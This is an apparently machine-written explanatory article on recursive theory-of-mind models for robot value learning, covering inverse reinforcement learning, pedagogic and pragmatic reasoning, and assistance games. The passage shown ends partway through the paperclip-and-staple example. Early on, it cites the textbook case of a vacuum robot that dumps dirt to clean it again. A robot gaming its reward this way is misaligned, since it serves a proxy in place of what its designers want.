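# Recursive theory-of-mind models of human intent for value learning in robots

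## Learning what a person wants from what they do

Recursive theory-of-mind models are mathematical models of how people choose their actions and words when they know that someone is trying to understand them. Roboticists use these models for value learning, which means inferring what a person wants from their behaviour or words instead of writing the objective down in advance. The models are recursive because the robot reasons about a person who is also reasoning about the robot. For example, if someone points at one of two mugs, the robot can treat the gesture as a sign of which mug the person wants. It can also consider that the person chose this gesture because they expected it to be enough for the robot to work out which mug they want.

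The research combines machine learning with the psychology of how people understand one another. It starts from inverse reinforcement learning, a simpler method without nesting.

### Why a robot might have to learn its objective

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error, using a reward function, which is a rule that gives better outcomes higher scores. The rule is easy to write for chess: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. It is harder to write for most household jobs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks where reinforcement learning offers no guidance on what the reward should be.

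A reward that looks sensible can also go wrong. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) takes an example from Russell and Norvig's AI textbook. If a designer rewards a vacuum robot for each act of cleaning up dirt, the robot's best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, over and over. The robot plans correctly, but the designer rewarded a stand-in for the clean floor they wanted.

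People who cannot write down what they want can usually still act on it, so their actions are evidence of what they want. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Ng and Russell introduced in 2000, uses observed behaviour to infer a reward function that would explain it. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and produces behaviour. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, contrasts IRL with behaviour cloning, in which a machine learns to reproduce an expert's actions, such as turning right at a particular intersection. That turn is no help in another city, but the driver's reason for it, perhaps a liking for quiet roads, still applies there.

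The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is a 2024 project on route planning in Google Maps. It used 110 million trips to fit a reward function with 360 million parameters, reflecting how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%.

A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn that the person wants coffee, without coming to want coffee itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues handle this by giving the robot a fixed objective, to maximise the person's reward, and having it learn what that reward is.

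### How the inference works

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. In value learning, the robot typically knows all of this except the reward function's goal parameter θ. This can be as simple as "coffee" or "tea", or it can be a list of weights for how much the person cares about speed, noise and spilt milk.

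The robot begins with a set of possible values of θ and a prior, P(θ), which is how probable it takes each of them to be before seeing anything. It also needs a likelihood: the probability that a person with a given θ would take a given action. Bayes' rule then combines them:

P(θ | action, state) ∝ P(action | state, θ) × P(θ)

After each action the person takes, the robot multiplies its belief in each θ by the probability that someone with that θ would have taken that action, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

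The likelihood is really a model of the person, and much of the difficulty in this field comes from it. The simplest choice is a person who always takes the best available action. That is too brittle, since one slip would give the true θ a probability of zero, and no later evidence could bring it back. Researchers therefore often assume a noisily rational person, also called a Boltzmann person, who usually picks good actions and sometimes picks worse ones:

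P(action | state, θ) = exp(β × Q(state, action; θ)) / Σ exp(β × Q(state, action′; θ))

Q is the total reward the person can expect after taking the action, and the sum runs over all the actions open to them. The parameter β sets how reliably they choose well. For a given β, the relative likelihood of choosing two options depends on the difference in their values. If one option is worth one unit more than another, the person is e^β times as likely to choose it, which is about 2.7 times at β = 1 and about 148 times at β = 5. At β = 0 they choose at random.

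Suppose a person is in a kitchen with coffee on the left and tea on the right, and a robot starts out 50% confident that they want each drink. A step to the left is worth one unit more than a step to the right if the person wants coffee, and one unit less if they want tea. At β = 1, one step left raises the robot's belief in coffee to 73%, and three steps left raise it to 95%. If the person goes left, left and then right, the belief falls back to 73%. At β = 5, a single step left raises the belief from 50% to 99.3%. A high β is useful when people rarely slip, but if that step was a slip, the robot is now almost certain of the wrong drink.

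A robot can therefore assume too little competence or too much. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a simulated navigation task, with a simulated person who chose demonstrations to be informative. The robot lost the least reward from not knowing the true θ when it assumed an intermediate level of rationality. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from watching, while one that expects perfect behaviour cannot distinguish between the many values of θ that make the same path optimal.

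The noise can represent people's mistakes. A second interpretation comes from economics. Rawat and Rust explain that the same formula follows from assuming that people always choose what is best for them, but the observer sees only part of what they care about. The robot's calculation is the same under both interpretations, but under the second, a low β reflects the observer's ignorance more than the person's carelessness.

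Even with the right β, behaviour alone does not determine the reward function, because different rewards can produce identical behaviour in one environment and different behaviour in another. The prior and a good model of the person must also help narrow down the possible rewards. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) cites studies in which learning the particular ways people choose suboptimally can improve the inferred reward.

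### Theory of mind

Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for explaining behaviour by what someone wants and believes. Premack and Woodruff (1978) said that an individual has a theory of mind if it attributes mental states to itself and others. They called it a theory because nobody can observe such states directly, and because it can be used to predict what others will do.

Premack and Woodruff showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, videotapes of a man trying to reach bananas that were overhead, outside his cage or behind a box. She then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors came on the problem where the man had to take cement blocks off the box before moving it. Premack and Woodruff thought Sarah understood that the man wanted the bananas and knew how to get them. They conceded that this experiment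 could not rule out that she had only recognised a familiar sequence of events and picked the picture that completed it.

The same distinction matters for robots. A program trained on past mornings may predict that a person will turn left at the fridge without representing coffee. If the coffee is moved to another shelf, that prediction fails, but a robot that has inferred the goal can plan the new route and expect the person to take it. In *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, Cuzzolin (2026) argues that pattern-based methods such as trajectory prediction can forecast what people do but cannot explain why.

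In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) modelled this everyday ability with almost the same calculation as the one above. The observer assumes that an agent plans noisily but sensibly towards a goal, then uses Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the agent's movements. Baker and colleagues call this inverse planning. To test it, they showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through a maze with three possible goals, A, B and C, and paused each animation to ask which goal the dot was heading for.

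Some of the mazes had a wall with a gap that offered a shorter way to B. When the dot went around the wall instead of through the gap, people judged B less likely to be its goal. The same path did not count against B when the wall was solid, because there was no shortcut to take. The inference depends on the paths the dot could have taken but didn't, and the likelihood captures this dependence.

The best of their models, which let the dot change its goal along the way, correlated with people's judgements at 0.97, but a crude rule, "the goal is whatever the dot last moved towards", reached 0.96. Most paths were easy and both methods got them right. The difference came from a small set of trials in which the latest moves fitted goals A and B equally well and only the earlier path favoured A. In those trials, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, as inverse planning predicts, while the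 crude rule made them about equally likely. In a second experiment, where people saw a whole path and judged what the goal had been earlier on, the correlations were 0.95 for the model and 0.91 for the rule. The evidence that people do something like inverse planning is therefore good, but it rests on fewer cases than one would assume from the 0.97 correlation.

Baker and colleagues also tried a model with a single fixed goal, and it did worst in the first experiment, at 0.82. It fitted best at β = 0.5, compared with 2.0 for the model with changing goals, because it could account for detours only as noise. More generally, anything a model leaves out about a person tends to make that person look less rational than they are.

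### Beliefs, and beliefs about beliefs

In these mazes the dot could see everything, so the models didn't have to infer its beliefs. Real people are often wrong about the world, and psychologists test whether children understand this with the false-belief task, which Wimmer and Perner introduced in 1983. A child watches one character put an object somewhere and leave, and then a second character moves it. The child is asked where the first character will look for the object on returning. To answer correctly, the child has to set aside where the object really is. A robot faces the same problem when someone who wants coffee opens a tin that the robot knows is empty, because the person doesn't know the coffee has run out. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extended inverse planning to such cases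 by inferring what an agent believes and perceives along with what it wants. Its model closely matched people's judgements in two experiments.

Theory of mind has orders because beliefs can be about other beliefs. *Syntactic Recursion Facilitates and Working Memory Predicts Recursive Theory of Mind* (Arslan, Hohenberger and Verbrugge, 2017) illustrates the orders with beliefs about a newspaper. If David thinks there is a newspaper on the table, his thought is about the world, and the paper calls this zero-order. If he thinks that Jessica knows there is a newspaper on the table, he is using first-order theory of mind. If he thinks that Jack believes that Jessica knows it, that is second-order.

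Children understand first-order false beliefs at around four and second-order ones between five and seven. *Exploring the Role of Theory of Mind in Moral Judgment* tested children's second-order understanding with a story about an ice-cream van. Two characters see the van in the park. Someone later tells each of them separately that it has moved to the church, and neither knows that the other has heard. The child is asked where the first character thinks the second will go for ice cream, and the correct answer is the park, although both characters know the van has moved. Adults can nest beliefs only a little further, and Premack and Woodruff put the comfortable limit at about four steps.

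For a robot, "she wants coffee" is a first-order inference. "She thinks I don't know where the coffee is" is a second-order one, because it is about what the person thinks the robot knows. *Operationalizing Theories of Theory of Mind* (Gurney, Marsella and colleagues, 2021) lists this kind of higher-order reasoning as a minimum requirement for an AI helper with a theory of mind, along with inferring people's beliefs from observation and making predictions from those beliefs.

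### Planning when something is hidden

A robot also has to act while it is still unsure what the person wants. The standard framework for this is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), for which the usual reference is Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*. A POMDP is an MDP in which the agent cannot see the whole state. The agent receives observations that depend on the state and uses Bayes' rule to update its belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. It chooses actions for both their effects and the information they provide about the state.

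*Partial Observability*, a set of lecture slides, gives a small example with two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a large reward. The agent can listen for a small penalty, and it hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. Starting from even odds, one growl on the left makes the left door 85% likely to hide the tiger, and a second growl on the same side makes it 97%. Whether to listen a third time depends on how bad it would be to open the tiger's door. For a value-learning robot, the unknown is θ instead of the tiger's location. Watching the person and asking them a question both correspond to listening, though a question takes some of their time.

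### A person who acts as if nobody is watching

The IRL calculation so far assumes that the person chooses actions only for their effect on the world, without considering the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this the demonstration-by-expert assumption, under which the person acts optimally in isolation. The noisily rational version allows for mistakes but still assumes that the person ignores the robot. The false-belief task similarly separates the observer from the person observed, since the child watches the story without taking part in it, as Jung (2026) points out in *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics*.

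This assumption seems harmless for Google Maps, since few drivers choose a route to teach the software. It is much less safe for a robot in a kitchen. Someone who just wants coffee takes the tin, fills the machine, presses the button and leaves. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, someone who wants the robot to make the coffee from now on might instead explain the steps, show the robot where the backup supplies are, and show it what to do if the pot has been on the hot plate too long. This takes longer than just making the coffee, but it teaches the robot much more effectively.

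A robot running standard IRL will misinterpret the lesson. For someone who only wants a drink, opening the cupboard with the spare coffee and closing it again is a pointless detour. The robot can treat the detour as an error or conclude that the person likes opening that cupboard, and the higher its β, the more it will favour the second explanation. The person actually opened the cupboard so that the robot would see what was inside, but the robot can't infer this because none of its hypotheses about the person's behaviour involve the robot itself.

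## People who teach and robots that expect to be taught

To recognise the open cupboard as a lesson, a robot needs to model the person as someone who predicts what a watching robot will conclude. Its model of the person must therefore include a model of the robot. Researchers build such models in layers, starting with a person who ignores the robot.

### Four roles and the recursion between them

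Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, define four roles:

- The **literal human** pursues the goal directly, like the noisily rational person in standard IRL.
- The **literal robot** infers the goal on the assumption that the human is literal.
- The **pedagogic human** chooses actions that will lead a literal robot to the right goal.
- The **pragmatic robot** infers the goal on the assumption that the human is pedagogic.

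Milli and Dragan call the last one a pedagogic robot. The word "pragmatic" comes from *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017), which compares this robot to a listener who works out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. The list could continue with a human who teaches a pragmatic robot and a robot that expects such teaching.

Two equations generate the whole sequence. Let d be a demonstration, such as a path the person walks. Hₖ(d | θ) is the probability that a level-k human gives that demonstration when the goal parameter is θ, and Rₖ(θ | d) is the level-k robot's belief in θ after seeing it. In a framework called cooperative inference, they depend on each other like this:

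Rₖ(θ | d) ∝ Hₖ(d | θ)

Hₖ₊₁(d | θ) ∝ Rₖ(θ | d)

The first line is Bayes' rule with a uniform prior, so the robot's belief is proportional to the human's likelihood. In the second line, the human's next likelihood is proportional to the robot's belief, so the human gives a demonstration more often the more it would make the robot believe in the true θ. This human cares only about being understood, though some models also include the reward from the task.

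Papers number the levels differently, so a "level-1" model in one may be quite different from a "level-1" model in another. Milli and Dragan put the literal human and literal robot at level 0, and the pedagogic human and pragmatic robot at level 1. Psychologists would count the same four roles as orders zero to three of theory of mind. The pedagogic human thinks about what the robot thinks she wants, which is second-order, and the pragmatic robot thinks about that reasoning, which is third-order. In economics, a level-0 player usually chooses at random, which a literal human does not do.

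### The grass and the pavement

Milli and Dragan illustrate the recursion with a person who can walk to a destination over grass or pavement. The robot is given that the pavement is always allowed and has to infer whether the grass is too. A literal walker takes each path half the time if the grass is allowed and always takes the pavement if it isn't.

Suppose the robot starts with a 50% belief that the grass is forbidden, then sees the person on the pavement. That observation has probability 1 if the grass is forbidden and 1/2 if it is allowed, so the literal robot's belief rises to 1 ÷ (1 + 1/2) = 2/3. If it had seen the person on the grass, it would have been certain that the grass is allowed.

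A pedagogic walker who may use the grass anticipates this. Walking on the grass would give the robot a belief of 1 in the truth, while the pavement would give it only 1/3. She chooses in proportion to these numbers, so she takes the grass 3/4 of the time and the pavement 1/4. For a pragmatic robot, the pavement is now stronger evidence, because she would probably have avoided it if the grass were allowed. Its belief that the grass is forbidden is 1 ÷ (1 + 1/4) = 4/5. Further rounds continue the pattern:

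| Level | How often a walker who may use the grass does so | Robot's belief that grass is forbidden, after seeing pavement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (literal) | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 1 (pedagogic and pragmatic) | 3/4 | 4/5 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 6/7 |
| 3 | 7/8 | 8/9 |

The belief approaches certainty as the recursion deepens. In Milli and Dragan's own example, the teacher is more decisive and always walks on the grass when it is allowed. Someone who expects such a teacher can conclude from a single walk on the pavement that the grass is forbidden.

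The pragmatic robot makes a mistake if the walker is literal. Of the literal walkers whom the robot sees on the pavement, a third are allowed on the grass and happened to take the pavement. The literal robot's 2/3 is then right and the pragmatic robot's 4/5 is too high. The error grows with more evidence. If the robot sees a literal walker take the pavement three days in a row, the odds that the grass is forbidden should be 8 to 1, but the pragmatic robot puts them at 64 to 1. It may take the longer route for months because of a coincidence. If a robot instead interprets a pedagogic walker literally, it is too unsure, at 2/3 when it should be at 4/5.

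A robot can also allow for both literal and pedagogic walkers. If it assigns them equal probability, seeing the walker on the pavement once raises its belief to 73%.

### Teaching by example

Roboticists took this recursion from research on how people teach each other. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, modelled a teacher who knows a concept and picks examples of it, and a learner who knows that the teacher is trying to help. The learner uses Bayes' rule, with the teacher's choice of examples as the likelihood. The teacher chooses data d for a hypothesis h according to

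P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

The parameter α sets how selective the teacher is. At α = 0, the teacher picks any true example with equal probability, and as α grows, the teacher favors the most helpful examples more strongly. Shafto and colleagues used α = 1 throughout, which gives the cooperative-inference equations above. Always choosing the most helpful example works if the teacher knows exactly what the learner already believes, but a weaker preference is safer when the teacher may be wrong about that.

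Since the teacher's choices and the learner's inferences depend on each other, the solution is a fixed point, a pair of strategies that no longer changes when each adjusts to the other. One way to find it is to start with a teacher who picks examples at random, then update the learner and the teacher in turn until their strategies stop changing. Shafto and colleagues stress that people may reach the same answer without working through these steps in their heads.

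The recursion can have more than one fixed point. Fisac and colleagues imagine a person with a blue and a red button who wants a robot to fetch either a blue or a red object. Pressing blue for red works as well as pressing blue for blue if the person and the robot both expect it. In Shafto and colleagues' model, the starting point determines which solution the recursion reaches. In value learning, the recursion starts from the literal human, whose ordinary behaviour gives the robot a first interpretation to build on.

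Shafto and colleagues tested the model with a game in which a teacher marks points on a board to help a learner find a hidden rectangle. The model predicts that two points inside the rectangle should go in opposite corners. A learner who expects helpful points will draw the tightest rectangle around them, and a teacher who expects this will use the corners. The study had 73 students, 18 of whom played the teacher. Adjusted for area, 87% of the points the teachers placed inside the rectangle were in corners. They placed nearly all of their outside points close to its edge.

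Learners who were told that a teacher had chosen the points drew rectangles with two inside points near the corners, as predicted. A comparison group did not, but its members had picked their own points to ask about, so the two groups differed in more than whether they were being taught.

A second experiment separated the two explanations. Shafto and colleagues gave 28 students a set of 27 lines of varying length and asked them to choose three to teach someone the range. Nearly half chose a short, a medium and a long line, whereas a random draw would mostly produce medium ones. Another 84 people then saw three lines and judged which new lines belonged to the same category. Some saw lines chosen by a teacher and others saw random ones, and the experimenters independently varied whether they described the lines as a teacher's choices or as random. People who believed a teacher had chosen the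 lines generalised less broadly. This is good evidence for pragmatic interpretation, since what people were told about the lines' source changed what they inferred from the same kind of examples.

Practice as a teacher also affected how people learned. In the rectangle game, students who had taught first showed all three effects that the model predicts for learners, while those who had only learned showed two. Shafto and colleagues suggest that full recursion is mentally demanding and that former teachers may save effort by remembering which examples go with which concept.

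### Cooperative communication in general

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication*, treat many such models as versions of one problem. Their theory applies optimal transport to moving a learner's belief. Optimal transport is a branch of mathematics that began with the question of how to move a pile of dirt into a new shape with the least effort. In the theory, conveying a hypothesis with an example takes little effort if the learner would readily infer that hypothesis from it.

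The solution comes from a procedure called Sinkhorn scaling. In the grass example, the literal walker's probabilities form a table with a row for each path and a column for each rule about the grass. Rescaling each row to add up to 1 gives the robot's beliefs. Rescaling each column to add up to 1 gives the next human's choices. Alternating between these two steps is the same as the recursion from level to level.

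Wang and colleagues prove that, as long as the procedure converges, small differences in what the partners assume about each other's starting beliefs, or about which examples fit which hypotheses, lead to only small differences in the final strategies. Even so, these differences can noticeably change what the robot believes. In the original example, deep recursion produces near-certainty only if nobody ever breaks the rule. If people who may not use the grass still stray onto it 1% of the time, running the recursion to the end gives the robot a belief of 91% after seeing the pavement, instead of certainty. If they stray 10% of the time, the figure is 75%.

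The theory also classifies models by how many steps of recursion they run. Shafto and colleagues' model runs until the recursion converges, while most of the robotics models that Wang and colleagues list stop after one step. Wang and colleagues argue that stopping early often leaves communication far from optimal and more sensitive to mistakes about the partner.

### Showing a task and doing it

*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) applied Shafto and colleagues' model to demonstrations and tested whether people act differently when they are teaching. In the first experiment, 59 people moved through a grid with three possible goals. Some only had to reach the goal, while others had to show a partner which goal it was. For each of two goals there were three trials, and the teachers took the more distinctive route on an average of 1.82 of them, compared with 1.05 for the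 others. The teachers did this even though reaching the goal would have shown the partner which one it was.

The second experiment is closer to value learning because the lesson had to apply to new situations. The grid had a goal worth 10 points and tiles in orange, purple and cyan. Each colour was either safe, with no penalty, or dangerous, in which case the player lost 2 points per step, so there were 8 possible reward functions. Ho and colleagues recruited 60 people and analysed data from 58. They told everyone which colours were safe. Half played only for points. The other half were also told that another person would watch their moves and apply the lesson to a different grid, and that this person's points would count towards the participant's own bonus.

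People who were only doing the task took efficient routes to the goal, while those showing it wandered over several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when plain white ones were available, and went back and forth. The showers revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the doers. These loops make sense as teaching, because someone who repeatedly steps onto orange would lose points if orange were dangerous, so an observer can be fairly sure that it is safe.

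The showers earned as many points as the doers, but only because extra steps on safe tiles carried no penalty, whereas a lesson in a kitchen takes time. In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) ran a second task in which teaching could lose players points. Players lost 1 point for each step and 10 for landing on a red tile. Green tiles threw the player two squares forward instead of one with probability 3/4 if the tiles were "strong" and 1/4 if they were "weak". Of the 80 players, 41 had to convey to a partner whether the green tiles were strong or weak, and they gained or lost 50 points depending on the partner's answer.

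These teachers jumped more often than the other players, and more of their jumps risked landing on red. A person who jumps towards a red tile shows that they expect to clear it, even if the jump fails, but an observer can learn this only by considering what the jumper was trying to do. Ho and colleagues also simulated teachers who assumed that observers would learn only from where the player landed. The simulated teachers jumped more but did not take the extra risks, so the human teachers' risky jumps are some of the best evidence that people model an observer who infers their intentions.

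To explain such behaviour, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, gave the demonstrator a combined reward:

reward for showing = task reward + κ × (observer's new belief in the true θ − observer's old belief)

The parameter κ sets how much the demonstrator cares about teaching. The demonstrator plans over both their position in the grid and the observer's current belief, so repeating a move can be worthwhile while the observer is still unsure. In the coloured-tile data, this model explained the showers' behaviour better than ordinary planning for seven of the eight reward functions, but the doers' behaviour for only one. At least in this task, people with no reason to teach are close to literal humans.

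### What observers learned from it

Ho and colleagues gave the demonstrations to a standard IRL method, which assumes that the person is just doing the task rather than teaching it. The method still recovered the true rewards better when people were trying to teach than when they were just doing the task.

Ho and colleagues later tested human observers with all 464 coloured-tile demonstrations. Each observer watched one and judged which colours were safe. Some were told that the player knew someone was watching and was trying to show which colours were safe. Two people watched each demonstration under each instruction, which let the researchers separate the effect of real teaching from the effect of expecting it.

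Real teaching multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.5, while telling observers to expect teaching multiplied them by only 1.14. For someone who would otherwise be right 80% of the time, real teaching would raise accuracy to about 86% and the instruction would raise it to 82%. In the jumping task, with 320 observers, real teaching more than doubled the odds of a correct answer, and the instruction had no detectable effect. Ho and colleagues suggest that the instruction had little room to help because observers chose between only two possibilities instead of eight.

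The grass example has the same imbalance. If the robot has to guess, it will guess "forbidden" after seeing the person take the pavement and "allowed" after seeing them cross the grass, whether it assumes a literal or a pedagogic walker. Those guesses are right 75% of the time with a literal walker and 87.5% of the time with a pedagogic one, so the whole gain comes from the human. A pragmatic robot differs from a literal one only in how sure it is. That matters if the robot has to weigh a longer route against the risk of ruining someone's lawn, but less than whether the person teaches at all.

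Expecting to be taught can have a larger effect when the action would otherwise look like an accident or a whim. Ho and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Butler and Markman in which an adult placed a block on some paperclips and the clips stuck to it. Four-year-olds then played with non-magnetic blocks, and they tried harder to make the clips stick if the adult had first said "Look, watch this" than if the adult had silently placed the block or appeared to drop it. Three-year-olds did not show this pattern. In Ho and colleagues' model, a literal observer treats the placement as noise because it doesn't help with tidying up, while a pragmatic observer concludes that the adult wanted the child to notice the magnetism.

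### Legible motion and optimal teaching

Ho and colleagues note that pedagogic demonstration is related to legible robot motion, which Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa studied in 2013 and which uses similar mathematics. In legible motion, the robot helps a person infer its goal. A robot arm reaching for the left of two mugs might swing further left than necessary so that the person can see early on which mug it is going for. The robot reasons about the person's inference, as a pedagogic human reasons about the robot's, but it is conveying its own immediate goal and does not have to learn anything from the person. Someone who takes a distinctive route through Ho and colleagues' three-goal grid is also moving legibly, whereas someone who loops over safe tiles conveys preferences that the learner can use elsewhere.

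Optimal teaching, also called machine teaching, finds the best set of examples for a known learning algorithm. Wang and colleagues classify it as a single step of the recursion in which the teacher always picks the top choice. The learner doesn't need to know it is being taught. Milli and Dragan's decisive walker, who always takes the grass when she is allowed to, is an optimal teacher for a literal robot. Real people are less consistent, and a robot that expects optimal teaching from them will read too much into the examples they left out.

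### How deep people reason

Economists have measured depth of reasoning in games where each player's best move depends on what the others do. In one well-known game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. If the others choose at random, the average will be about 50, so the best guess is 33. If they have all worked that out, the best guess is 22. Repeating this reasoning leads to 0, the equilibrium, but a player who chooses 0 will probably lose if the others have stopped earlier.

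In level-k models, a level-0 player chooses at random and each higher level responds to the level just below, so level 1 guesses 33 and level 2 guesses 22. Cognitive hierarchy theory, developed by Colin Camerer, Teck Ho and Kuan Chong, assumes instead that each player responds to a mixture of all the lower levels. The theory gives the number of steps a Poisson distribution, and an average of 1.5 steps fits the data from many games. With that average, about 22% of people would take no steps, 33% would take one, 25% would take two and the remaining fifth would take more. A player who takes two steps would then guess about 27, because some opponents are still choosing at random. In *Caltech's Colin Camerer Makes a Game of Economic Theory*, a Caltech profile, Camerer says of the number of steps, "Usually, it's just one step."

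The survey *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* finds that these models often predict people's first responses to a game better than equilibrium does. They also capture mistakes that equilibrium analysis misses. *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning* (2025) gives the examples of bidders who fail to see that winning an auction may mean they have overpaid, and players who exaggerate in messages to each other.

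Adults can nest beliefs more deeply than this, so the limit in games seems to depend more on how far people bother to reason, or how far they expect others to. Cooper, Fatas and colleagues (2024), in *Consistent depth of reasoning in level-k models*, had people play five classes of games and found each person's depth of reasoning "pervasively inconsistent", both within and between classes. Confusion, low cognitive ability and changing beliefs about the other players could not easily explain this. If the same is true of teaching, a robot cannot measure someone's depth in one task and rely on it in the next.

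Findings from economic games may not apply entirely to teaching. Players in an auction have competing interests, whereas a teacher and a learner want the same outcome and can rely on shared habits, so they may communicate well with little explicit recursion. The first step of recursion also differs, because a player in an economic game is responding to random choices, while a person teaching a robot is already responding to a robot that assumes sensible behaviour.

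Each further level also adds less. Milli and Dragan point out that, in theory, going deeper is always better for both partners if they do it together. In the grass example, the robot guesses correctly 75% of the time when the walker is literal, 87.5% at level 1, 91.7% at level 2 and 93.8% at level 3. The first step of teaching adds 12.5 points, and the next two together add about half as much. Ho and colleagues similarly conclude that, for predicting people, cognitive hierarchies gain their power within a few layers. Wang and colleagues argue for continuing until the recursion settles, but their argument concerns how well two ideal partners could communicate, not how well a model describes real ones.

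Standard level-k models also assume that players think they are a step ahead of everyone else. *Magic Mirror on the Wall, Who Is the Smartest One of All?* (Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland, 2025) presents an experiment designed to detect players who don't fit this assumption, including those who believe an opponent reasons more deeply than they do. Someone teaching a robot could easily believe this of the robot. If they expect a literal robot to reason pragmatically, they may give it a hint that it cannot understand.

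## The assistance game, in which only the human knows the goal

The recursive models of teaching describe how people choose examples once they have decided to teach. They don't address whether teaching is worth the trouble. Showing a robot where the spare coffee is takes time, which is worthwhile only if the robot makes coffee later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built this trade-off into a game they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which later papers mostly call an assistance game.

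### The elements of the game

The game extends the Markov decision process by adding a second player and hiding the goal from one of the two. It consists of:

- S, the states the world can be in, such as where the coffee, tea and cups are
- A_H and A_R, the actions open to the human and to the robot, which can differ
- T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions
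- Θ, the possible values of the goal parameter θ, such as "coffee" and "tea"
- R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), a single reward function that scores both players
- P₀(s, θ), the probability of each combination of starting state and goal
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1

The game begins with a state and a θ drawn from P₀. Only the human sees θ, but both players know P₀, so the robot starts with a correct prior and the human knows that prior. At every step, both players see the state, choose their actions, see what the other did and receive the same reward. θ stays the same throughout. The robot's policy can depend on past states and actions but not on past rewards, which could reveal θ.

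In an assistance game the robot has no interests of its own, and the only obstacle is that it doesn't know θ. Economists study a related problem in which an employer has to motivate an employee whose interests differ from the employer's.

### Why the human teaches and the robot learns

The reward function contains no bonus for teaching or learning. The human still has a reason to teach, because her score includes everything the robot will do for her later, and a robot that knows θ can help her more. If the robot already knows that she wants coffee, or the game will end before it can help, she gains nothing by teaching and should just make the coffee.

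The robot also has a reason to learn, because its score is the human's actual reward and it gains nothing from being confident about the wrong drink. It should watch her or ask a question whenever what it learns could improve its later actions enough to make up for the delay.

Teaching is an explicit aim in optimal teaching and in Ho and colleagues' combined reward, where κ sets how much the demonstrator cares about teaching. In an assistance game, the value of a lesson instead comes from what the robot can do with it. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) cites experiments by Woodward and colleagues in which neural networks trained on an assistance game learned to share information, seek it and ask questions without being rewarded for doing so.

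### An earlier model with a passive human

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) had already described an assistant that doesn't know its user's goal. In the paper's hidden-goal MDP, the user has one of a finite set of goals, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open, and takes turns with the assistant. The assistant sees everything except the goal and tries to maximise the user's reward. One test system tracked people's clicks through folders on a computer and offered shortcuts to the folder they seemed to be looking for.

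The user in this model follows a fixed policy, which depends on the state and the goal and "need not be optimal in any sense". Only the assistant makes decisions, and it treats the user as a part of the environment that provides clues about the goal. This works well for finding files in folders, since people have little reason to teach the computer which file they want. The model cannot describe someone who explains more when the robot seems confused and stops once it understands, because the user's policy does not depend on what the robot believes.

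Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model the human as a second decision-maker. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) explains why the robot can then no longer treat her as part of its environment. If she plans for changes in the robot's belief, her behaviour depends on what the robot intends to do, so the environment would change whenever the robot changed its plan.

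Researchers still use the simpler version when they assume a fixed human policy. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) do this in *AssistanceZero* to train a building assistant for Minecraft. They call the robot's side of the problem an assistance POMDP, and its solution is the robot's best response to that one human policy.

### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues work through a small game in which a human and a robot make office supplies. The human goes first and can make two staples, one staple and one paperclip, or two paperclips. The robot sees her choice and can then make 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each. The goal parameter θ is equally likely at the start to be any value between 0 and 1. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ.

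A literal expert thinks only about her own two items. Two staples are worth 2(1 − θ) to her, two paperclips are worth 2θ, and one of each is always worth 1. So she makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. One of each is a best choice only at θ = 0.5, where all three options tie.

The robot's best response uses standard IRL. If it sees two staples, it concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5. The reward is linear in θ and the robot will learn nothing more before it acts, so it can plan as if θ were its average, 0.25. Ninety staples are then worth 90 × 0.75 = 67.5, against 50 for the mixed batch, so it makes staples. If it sees two paperclips, it makes 90 paperclips by the same reasoning. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, because 90 of one kind would be worth only 45.

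A human who knows that the robot will respond like this is really choosing between three totals:

| Human makes | Robot then makes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ |

She switches from staples to the mixed pair where the first two totals are equal:

92(1 − θ) = 51, so θ = 41/92 ≈ 0.446

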